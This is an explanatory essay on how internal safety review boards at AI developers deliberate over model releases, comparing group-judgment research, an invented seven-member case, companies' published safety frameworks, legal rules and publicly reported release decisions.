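# How internal safety review boards at AI developers should structure their deliberation

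## What a safety review board decides and how a group can get it wrong

A safety review board is a group inside an AI company that examines a model's risks and recommends or decides whether to release it. Companies use various names for these groups, and some leave the work to one or two executives. Members rely mostly on tests that other staff have run, and the results rarely settle the release decision. For example, a model's safeguards may stop most attacks but fail against a few, and the board then has to judge whether that is safe enough.

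How the board's members should reach that judgment is more a question about groups than about AI. Statisticians and psychologists have studied group judgment for over a century, though very little of their evidence comes from AI companies.

### The release decision and its two errors

A release decision is the choice to deploy a model, hold it back, or deploy it under conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes this decision as the end of a loop in which the company estimates the risk, compares it with criteria set beforehand, adds safeguards if the risk is too high, and estimates the risk again. If the risk stays too high, the company can halt the deployment or recall a model already in use. A company can also limit a release by widening access gradually, or by keeping the model on its own servers, where it can monitor how people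 use it and cut off their access. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot get them back.

A board has at least four options: release, hold, release with conditions, or ask for more tests. More tests are worth the delay only if some possible result would change the decision.

The same choices arise when a company deploys a model internally. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. They also note that developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, with biological weapons assessed separately from cyberattacks. This leaves open a question any board will face, which is whether a single unacceptable risk should rule out a model that passes on everything else.

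A board can err by releasing a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. With the same evidence, a stricter standard makes harmful releases rarer and needless holds more common. How strict the standard should be depends on how much harm each error does. If a harmful release does nine times as much damage as a needless hold, releasing has the lower expected loss only when the chance of serious failure is below one in ten. At exactly one in ten, the expected losses are equal (0.1 × 9 for releasing, 0.9 × 1 for holding). Nobody has a reliable figure for that ratio, and the possibility of irreversible harm raises it. To make both errors rarer, a board needs better evidence or better use of the evidence it has.

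Boards also get poor feedback on their decisions. A harmful release may cause a visible incident, but when a board holds a model needlessly, nobody sees that the launch would have been harmless. Even a visible outcome is weak evidence about a single judgment, since a release with a 10% chance of serious failure will avoid it nine times in ten.

### Who decides, and in what order

An advisory board weighs the evidence and sends a recommendation to executives, who may overrule it. A deciding body, which can be a committee or one or two named officers, gives or refuses approval. A committee of company directors oversees management's decisions and, in some companies, can reverse them.

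*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on these roles separately. Ten earned at least half marks for setting out how they make go/no-go decisions, but the median score for having a dedicated risk committee at management level was zero. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves releases together with the chief executive. Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had set up a formal management committee for these risks. The scores measure what companies had published by 2025, which may differ from what they do.

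How a board should deliberate depends on whether it advises or decides. An advisory board can pass a disagreement upward with the minority's reasons attached, but a deciding board has to settle on one answer, so a lone objector's view is lost unless it changes the outcome. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use internally, proposes that a team of technical and governance staff write the report and a higher-level independent board, possibly of outside experts, make the decision. The proposal comes with the caveat that even an external board's effectiveness depends on how much authority it has and who can overrule or disband it.

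Whichever body makes the final decision, a review can follow the same five stages. First, staff put together a review file with the test results, the risk analysis and their recommendations. The file may include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. Next, members read the file and each forms a private judgment. They then discuss it, in a meeting or in writing. After that, the group reaches a decision, using a rule that combines its members' views into one outcome. The last stage is recording what the group decided and why.

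Private judgment is the stage a board can most easily lose. Members who read the file will form some opinion before the meeting, but unless they write their opinions down, nobody can tell afterwards whether the discussion improved those opinions or just moved them towards the chair's.

### Bias and noise

Bias, in the statistical sense, is error in a common direction. If everyone on a board is too optimistic about a safeguard that their own company built, the board is biased. Noise is chance variation in people's answers to the same question, caused by mood, habit or what they happened to notice. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, the psychologist explains that bias and noise count toward error in the same way, since the average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. Noise is harder to spot because it can't be seen in a single judgment. At one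 insurance company, executives expected underwriters who priced the same case to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%.

Whole committees can be noisy too. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) cites NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference whose organisers twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). A release board might be more consistent, because it has no quota to fill and doesn't have to choose among many similar papers. A company could test this without knowing the right answer, by giving the same review file to two groups of staff and comparing their decisions. Kahneman recommends this kind of test, which he calls a noise audit.

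Averaging several people's estimates reduces noise, because guesses that are too high partly cancel guesses that are too low. It does not reduce a bias that everyone shares. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) gives an exact rule, the diversity prediction theorem: the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. By this measure, the group's average never does worse than its members do on average, and it does better only if their estimates differ, as they will when their errors are independent.

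Recruiting for disagreement does not necessarily make a board more accurate. The same paper notes that wilder guesses increase the spread of estimates and can also increase their average error. In random groups drawn from real sets of estimates, it found no significant correlation between a group's diversity and its accuracy. Adding members does not reliably help either. Arbuzov calculates that twelve evaluators with very similar training (a correlation of 0.9 between their biases) remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their noise falls to less than a third of one person's, so they agree more closely while staying almost as wrong. Colleagues at one company who have all read the same file may have biases nearly as correlated as these.

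Beating the average member is also a modest achievement. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) found that in real forecasts the group's average beat every individual less than 2% of the time, and beat most individuals in fewer than 70% of cases. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) is more favourable to groups. It compared the average with a random member, and the average did better even among sports bettors whom experimenters had steered into biased predictions. In their analysis, relying on one person is better only when the group can identify its best member with certainty. A release board sometimes comes close to that, when one member knows something the others do not.

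### An invented case

In this invented example, seven board members reviewing a model each estimate the chance that its safeguards will fail seriously within six months.

| Member | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chair | 3% |
| Product lead | 2% |
| Policy lead | 5% |
| Security lead | 5% |
| Alignment lead (responsible for whether the model behaves as its developers intend) | 8% |
| Biosecurity specialist | 30% |
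| Outside adviser | 20% |

Only the biosecurity specialist has seen a late test result.

The seven estimates have a mean of 10.4% and a median (the middle value) of 5%. If the threshold for holding the model were 10%, the board would hold it if it used the mean and release it if it used the median. Suppose the true chance is 25%. The members' average squared error is then 307 (in squared percentage points), the spread of their estimates is 95, and the squared error of the mean is the difference, 212, so the mean is 14.6 points too low. The mean is closer to the truth than five of the seven members, as the theory would suggest, but the specialist and the adviser each miss by only five points.

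Averaging does poorly here because five people err in the same direction, and because the specialist's 30% reflects a fact rather than chance. Kahneman makes an exception for teams whose members bring different expertise, because their judgments ought to differ. The board would do better to ask the specialist how they reached 30%. It should also ask the adviser, who reached 20% without the test result and may have had a good reason or made a lucky guess. The case is similar to, but simpler than, what psychologists call a hidden profile, a problem that a group can solve only by pooling facts that each member holds alone.

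Discussion can help the board find the missing fact, but it can also keep that fact from coming up. *Four failures of deliberating groups* lists the ways this happens, and all four could occur here. If the chair opens with 3% and the product lead follows with 2%, the policy and security leads may agree and keep their doubts to themselves. This is an information cascade, in which people copy earlier choices and set aside what they privately know. Some copy because they trust the earlier speakers, others to protect their reputations. Discussion can also amplify an error that most members already hold, and it can make a group that leans towards release favour it more strongly. Finally, groups tend to dwell on what everyone already knows, so the seven could spend an hour on the shared file and never get to the late result.

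### Earlier work on AI review boards

Writers on AI governance have said much more about how to set up a board than about how its members should deliberate. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers five design choices: a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Its definition of an ethics board extends beyond release decisions and includes Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, but its comparison of internal and external boards applies directly to safety review. An internal board gets information more easily, but management can disband it, and its members have less protection if they argue for unwelcome measures.

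Two examples of board failure have little to do with deliberation. Google shut down an external advisory council one week after announcing it, following protests over two of its members. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned when the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting the board.

Schuett and colleagues expect virtually all boards to vote, and they list eleven procedural questions, including the size of the majority, the quorum, abstentions, proxy votes and minutes. They point out that a very high majority or quorum could bias a board towards inaction. For a safety review board, the effect would depend on the default, since a deadlock might stop a launch at some companies and let it go ahead at others. The list includes the choice between paper ballots and a show of hands, but not who speaks first, whether members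 commit to a view before the discussion, or whether anyone is assigned to argue against the proposal.

Evidence from working boards is limited. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners in the summer of 2023. Eight reported an internal board that reviewed algorithms or AI. Three of these boards had no power to decide. One decided by majority vote, one by unanimous vote, one through its co-chairs and two by consensus. Four interviewees, all in health care or finance, described reviews conducted mostly in writing. At one organisation, developers used to present their reports to the board, until scheduling became too difficult.

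Almost all the interviewees struggled to say what success would look like. Some boards counted reviews and approvals, and one in finance measured success by a lack of public failures. A count of approvals cannot show whether a hold was needless, and a clean public record may be luck. The commercial pressure the interviewees described mostly discouraged caution. Of the 17, 13 mentioned tension with profit, and seven said governance seemed to lose money by slowing development.

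Hadley and colleagues chose a small, varied sample and do not present it as representative. Six of the eight boards were in health care or finance, and the only technology board was one of those without decision power. The interviews covered who sat on each board, how often it met and how it gave approval, but not the order in which members spoke or what happened to dissenting views.

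## What AI companies' published rules say about review

Most large AI developers publish a safety framework describing how they test models for severe risks and who approves a release. These frameworks contain a lot about tests and safeguards, a fair amount about who has authority over what, and very little about how reviewers should reach a judgment together.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both set out their review steps clearly enough to follow one at a time, but only OpenAI's provides for a standing review committee.

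### OpenAI: a committee that advises

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly adds to existing ways of causing severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could open up a new way of causing such harm, with no ready precedent. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

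The first step is to decide whether a model needs review. The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some agents that only its own staff will use, and big changes to how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights. In unclear cases, the SAG, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the rules apply.

Staff then run a set of automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report, though OpenAI does not name the team that drafts it. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean testing by human experts or a laboratory study. The scores alone do not decide the outcome, because OpenAI wants a holistic judgment that also considers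 how sound the tests were. Setting the scores beforehand makes it harder to change the standard after seeing a result, but the SAG can still use its broad discretion to explain away a score it dislikes.

For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the risk that remains and any notable limitations. The SAG again has three options:

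- It can recommend deployment, if it is confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
- It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
- It can find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones, or a more limited deployment.

OpenAI doesn't quantify "sufficiently" or "confident", so two members who both estimate a 5% chance of failure could still disagree about what to recommend. It tells the SAG to keep further demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating severe harm, which in practice mildly discourages needless holds. For models at or approaching the Critical level, OpenAI instead calls for "extreme caution".

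Every recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

Appendix B of the framework also lets leadership decide without the SAG's participation, which OpenAI explains by saying that the SAG cannot "filibuster". The purpose is sensible, since the SAG would have an unintended veto if it could block a launch by failing to report. But OpenAI attaches no conditions to the power, so leadership doesn't have to show that the matter is urgent or record why it went ahead alone. Urgency would be a weak reason anyway, because the same appendix has a fast track for risks that develop quickly. Under the rule, if the SAG deadlocks, the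 decision passes to leadership and the launch does not stop automatically.

### Who picks the members, and what the chair can do

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG). Members serve one-year terms, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says it aims to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, and it expects the role of chair to rotate.

The executives who receive the SAG's advice also choose its members and decide each year who stays, so a member who wants another term has some reason to soften unwelcome advice. There is no public evidence that this has happened. The group needs members who know the company's systems, which limits how far outsiders could replace them. But the directors, who can already reverse decisions, could appoint the members instead, which would weaken the incentive to soften advice without reducing the group's expertise.

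The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". OpenAI does not mention voting, a quorum or the number of members. In the invented case of the seven reviewers, the chair put the chance of serious failure at 3% and the biosecurity specialist put it at 30%. Under OpenAI's rule, the chair could decide to recommend deployment, and leadership would receive that recommendation with its rationale. A conscientious chair would mention the specialist's estimate, but Appendix B does not require it.

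Giving one person the final say avoids ties and makes somebody answerable for the outcome. But the SAG only advises, so it could send leadership a split opinion instead, and leadership would then know that the people who studied the evidence most closely disagreed.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. This lets staff notice when leadership has departed from the advice, but it may not tell them whether the SAG was unanimous. The SAG can also choose to ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, which it then considers with the other material.

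### OpenAI's second framework and its planned rewrite

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, explains to regulators how the company meets its obligations in California and the European Union. It widens the range of harms under review but doesn't change the decision process, and it refers readers to Appendix B for the details of deployment governance. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold of thousands of deaths, and it adds harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Reviewers may therefore have to judge the same model against two definitions of serious harm, and they need to specify which one an estimate refers to.

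The newer framework also requires OpenAI, when it accepts a model's remaining risk, to document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. The SAG's recommendations inform this document. Later reviewers can use it to check whether any of the listed conditions has come about. However, it states the position of the company as a whole, so it does not show what individual SAG members expected.

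On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company had concluded that the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the existing framework when it designated Astra its first Critical model, according to its *Path to Astra*. A new text may have replaced Version 2 since then.

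At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's safety framework and makes a recommendation, and leadership makes the final decision, as in the standard process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the directors approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects most of the directors.

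It is also unclear whether OpenAI still has a preparedness team. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) covers a Financial Times report that the company disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. The dispute matters because the SAG depends on reports that other staff prepare, and no rule about deliberation can make up for too little information in those reports.

### Anthropic: a report, its critics and two officers

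Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026. The policy's web page, last updated on December 2, still lists that version as current (Anthropic, 2026). The review process centres on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier reports described.

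Subject experts at Anthropic assess the risks and draft a report. The company then asks for internal feedback, focusing on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. It usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback too. The drafters may use the comments to improve the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then review the report and feedback, and decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans can proceed. After approving the report, they promptly share it, their decisions and the internal feedback with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

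The most valuable feature of this process is that the criticism is included with the report, so a director can read colleagues' objections even if they didn't persuade the chief executive and the RSO. OpenAI's rules do not guarantee that directors will see a SAG member's disagreement with the chair.

Anthropic leaves out several details that would affect the quality of the criticism. It does not specify how many colleagues comment, who chooses them, or whether they can see one another's remarks, as people usually can in a shared document. If they can, the first few comments may influence what the others write about. The drafters do not have to answer each objection, and Anthropic does not specify whether the directors receive the comments in full or only in summary.

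Anthropic also publishes few rules for the two officers, and does not explain what happens if they disagree. The RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, which suggests that a release needs approval from both officers. Requiring both approvals makes harmful releases less likely and needless holds more likely, but only to the extent that the two officers judge independently. If the RSO hears the chief executive's view first and defers to it, the second approval adds little. The policy describes the RSO as a designated member of staff, but does not specify who appoints the RSO, for how long, or who can remove them. OpenAI discloses more on these points about its SAG.

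The companies also differ on timing. Anthropic's directors and trustees normally see the report after the officers have approved it. The policy gives them no explicit power to reverse that approval, though directors may well have that power by virtue of their office. OpenAI's policy explicitly gives its directors this power.

### Releases between reports

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes a separate analysis of that model. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it does so within 30 days of determining this. The steps for gathering feedback and notifying directors refer only to Risk Reports. The RSO must still approve deployment decisions made between Risk Reports, but Anthropic does not specify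 whether colleagues get the same chance to criticise a shorter analysis before a launch.

Some internal deployments happen between reports and would otherwise escape review, so the next report has to explain how the company made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable given anything learned since. Few other rules in either company's framework require reviewers to revisit a past judgment. The rule is worth having, although the company is assessing its own decision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review before internal deployment and another in which Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment.

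### Outside reviewers and compliance checks

Anthropic also plans for outside organisations to review its Risk Reports. A full external review is required only when a report covers a model that can dramatically automate AI research and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers.

These reviewers have the clearest duty in either company's rules to state any disagreement. They must say whether they dispute any of the report's key claims and why, and Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. No employee could meet that standard, so there is good reason to seek an outside opinion as well as internal criticism.

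However, the outside opinion tends to come late, after the chief executive and the RSO have approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to the directors and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It says it will try to move towards finishing the external review before the directors and trustees conduct theirs, and that it may require this later. Even then, the chief executive and the RSO might still decide before seeing the external review.

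About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. This check could still help with deliberation, because procedures are much easier to audit than judgments. An auditor can confirm from dated files that reviewers submitted estimates before a meeting, but would struggle to confirm that a risk assessment was "adequate". Such checks can find lapses like those in Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy, which lists a set of evaluations that finished three days late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

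*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as a welcome gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The same caution applies to everything a company publishes about its internal review.

### When a company compares itself with its rivals

A company may argue that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. Reviewers can find this argument hard to reject because it is sometimes true, but it can also justify almost any release in a competitive market. The two companies guard against its misuse in different ways.

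OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival's riskier release only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The usual decision-makers still make the decision. Even without such a change, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards.

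At Anthropic, when a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the directors and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and the officers' approval is not enough. If the company judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk and relies partly on the comparison to justify going ahead, the report must also describe how rivals' capabilities and safeguards compare with Anthropic's, how this affected the assessment, and what benefits the company sees in continuing.

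Requiring extra approval is reasonable when an argument suits the people making it. The requirement's weak point is that Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the comparison played a "major role". If the chief executive and the RSO do, they decide when their own approval is not enough. The directors receive the report and the feedback afterwards, so they could challenge that judgment. OpenAI's conditions are harder to avoid unnoticed because one of them is a public statement, but they do not involve anyone new in the decision.

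### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The other large developers describe their decision-makers more briefly. The editions described here date from 2025, and some companies may have revised them since.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* allows deployment of a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels only after the appropriate governance body finds the model's safety case adequate. The February 2025 edition named three councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability. This arrangement is closer to a deciding committee than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic, but Google DeepMind does not explain how a council reaches its finding.

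Under Microsoft's February 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff send their assessments and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance. The recommendation must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates then decide. Because the recommendation argues for deployment, someone would need to make sure that the case against deployment gets equal care.

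Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) has a similar structure. Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with reviewers from other disciplines as needed. A leadership group then approves the release, asks for more testing or requires further safeguards. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) gives the go/no-go decision to senior leaders, who review the evidence on safeguards when a model reaches a critical capability threshold. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI planned to designate "risk owners" for particular risks but described no group that reviews a release together.

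At most of these companies, senior executives make the final decision after specialists prepare the evidence. Whoever drafts the recommendation may report the specialists' disagreements to the executives or leave them out.

### What the law requires

Two sets of legal rules affect internal review. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

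SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy a model or use one extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out these processes. The law leaves the design to the company, so a voting committee, a single executive or a pair of officers could each satisfy it.

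The Code goes further into the division of labour. Its safety chapter distinguishes four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company handles systemic risk, which could fall to a committee of directors or another independent body;
- owning the risks, which falls to executives and the managers under them;
- supporting and monitoring that work, for example through a chief risk officer;
- providing assurance that the process is adequate, for example through internal audit.

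Under the Code's model arrangement, the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run the core business activities that may produce the risk, such as research and development. This gives at least one senior person who monitors a model's risks some independence from the people who build it. OpenAI has assigned the oversight that the Code requires to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* does not explain how those directors' oversight relates to the SAG's advice or the chief executive's final decision.

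The Code is also the only one of these legal texts to address disagreement directly. Signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. Examples include letting staff openly discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk, giving the people who assess risk enough independence to do so without bias, and staff surveys showing that people feel comfortable raising concerns. A company could meet these expectations by, for example, collecting private estimates before a meeting or having a manager sincerely tell everyone to speak up, although the second is much harder to verify.

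SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and require large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. These provisions are important for serious cases but poorly suited to an ordinary review. A member who rates the risk higher than the chair does may have no violation to report and may not be sure the danger is real. How the company runs its meeting will determine whether anyone considers the disagreement.

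### What the texts specify about deliberation

These gaps matter more as the tests become less decisive. In February 2026, when Anthropic determined that a new model had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, it acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already begun to rely more on judgment in 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for directors to approve them beforehand. Both reasons are sound, but this approach depends more on the people judging the argument than fixed tests did.

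The table covers the version of each framework discussed above. "Not specified" means only that the company has not published a rule. The company may have an unpublished rule or an established habit, and some teams may already follow most of these practices. The anonymity column covers the views reviewers give during a review, not separate channels for reporting misconduct.

| Company | Private first judgments | Speaking order | Voting | Anonymity | Assigned dissent | Record of disagreement |
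|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; the chair makes the SAG's final decisions | Not specified | Not specified | SAG's decision and reasoning recorded; minority views not specified |
| Anthropic | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; the chief executive and RSO decide | Not specified | Colleagues asked to find weaknesses; no one assigned to oppose | Internal feedback goes to directors and the Trust; external reviewers asked to publish disagreements |
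| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; a governance body decides | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; executives or their delegates decide | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; a leadership group decides | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
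| Amazon | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; senior leaders decide | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| xAI | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

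## Release decisions on the public record

Companies rarely explain how they reached a release decision. Outsiders learn about these decisions mostly from former employees, reporters' unnamed sources and the documents companies publish at launch. The resulting sample is lopsided, because people tend to leak when they think a review went wrong, and companies tend to publicise a delay when it makes them look careful. Routine reviews leave little public record beyond a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. The known cases can therefore show how a review might go right or wrong, but not how often either happens.

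### The joint Microsoft and OpenAI board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. In 2022, months before GPT-4 became public, Microsoft tested an early version with some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Kevin Roose reported the test in the New York Times in June 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

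According to Keach Hagey's account in the Wall Street Journal (March 2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor after a board meeting. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, then a director, asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one. By the same account, Altman told a senior colleague in 2023 that the legal department thought a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review, but the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

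Much of this account comes from one side of the conflict in which OpenAI's directors briefly removed Altman in November 2023, and the joint board's records are not public. It is also unclear who at Microsoft authorised the test in India, or what safety evidence that person had. Launches could go ahead without the joint board's members, so better discussion among them would not have helped. Toner could have answered her question in minutes from a dated list of approvals open to every director.

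### GPT-4o and compressed testing

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Two months later the Washington Post, citing unnamed insiders, reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one insider said. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. *OpenAI is plagued by safety concerns*, a Verge article from that month, placed the report in a growing list of complaints about the company's safety practices.

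The insiders objected to the process but did not show that the result was wrong. OpenAI ran the tests and rated the model's risk as medium, a level its framework at the time allowed for release. But the public record does not show who approved the release, whether anyone argued for more time, or what OpenAI would have done if a bad result had arrived after the invitations went out. The company published the system card in August, so outsiders could not examine the evidence for almost three months.

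Testing time seems to have stayed short. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had only days to assess OpenAI's new models, while some had up to six months for GPT-4. Shorter tests leave less time to follow up on strange results, though they are not necessarily worse, because companies have automated much of the work.

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, people disputed whether the company had reviewed the model's safety at all. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, wrote that xAI did nothing to assess safety before deployment and document the findings. He conceded that Google and OpenAI had published some system cards late, but said they had at least done the tests. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had run some tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism observed that outsiders could not tell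 whether xAI had tested the model.

Companies sometimes delay a launch. In July 2025, Sam Altman announced a second delay to OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. According to Samaa TV, his reason was that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. The announcement did not mention a particular test result, so the delay may have reflected the higher stakes of an open release more than any new evidence.

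### Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy required these safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, although it had not established that the model did.

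The release section of the system card describes the review in more detail than most companies give. One team tested the model and wrote a report on its capabilities, and another team wrote a critique of the report. Normally both documents would have gone to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). This time the results were hard to interpret, so the two teams held several more rounds of discussion first. In one trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with the model's help as those who had only the internet. Anthropic considered this result too close to its threshold to dismiss.

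Anthropic released the model with added safeguards instead of releasing it as usual or holding it back. Because it acted on "cannot rule out", the teams had to agree only on whether they could be confident that the model was below the threshold, not on whether it had crossed it. The safeguards required extra security work and blocked some requests from legitimate users, a small burden compared with the harm they were meant to prevent. The system card does not describe where the two teams disagreed, or whether the chief executive and the RSO reached the same view independently.

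### Claude Mythos Preview and outside pressure on releases

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general release because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to the model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. This suggests that the company's written rules did not cover the risk that most worried its leaders.

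The evidence for the restriction was good but incomplete. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months of restricted access may have given defenders a head start, though nobody has published an estimate of how much harm it prevented. The public record does not show whether anyone at Anthropic argued for a wider or narrower release in April.

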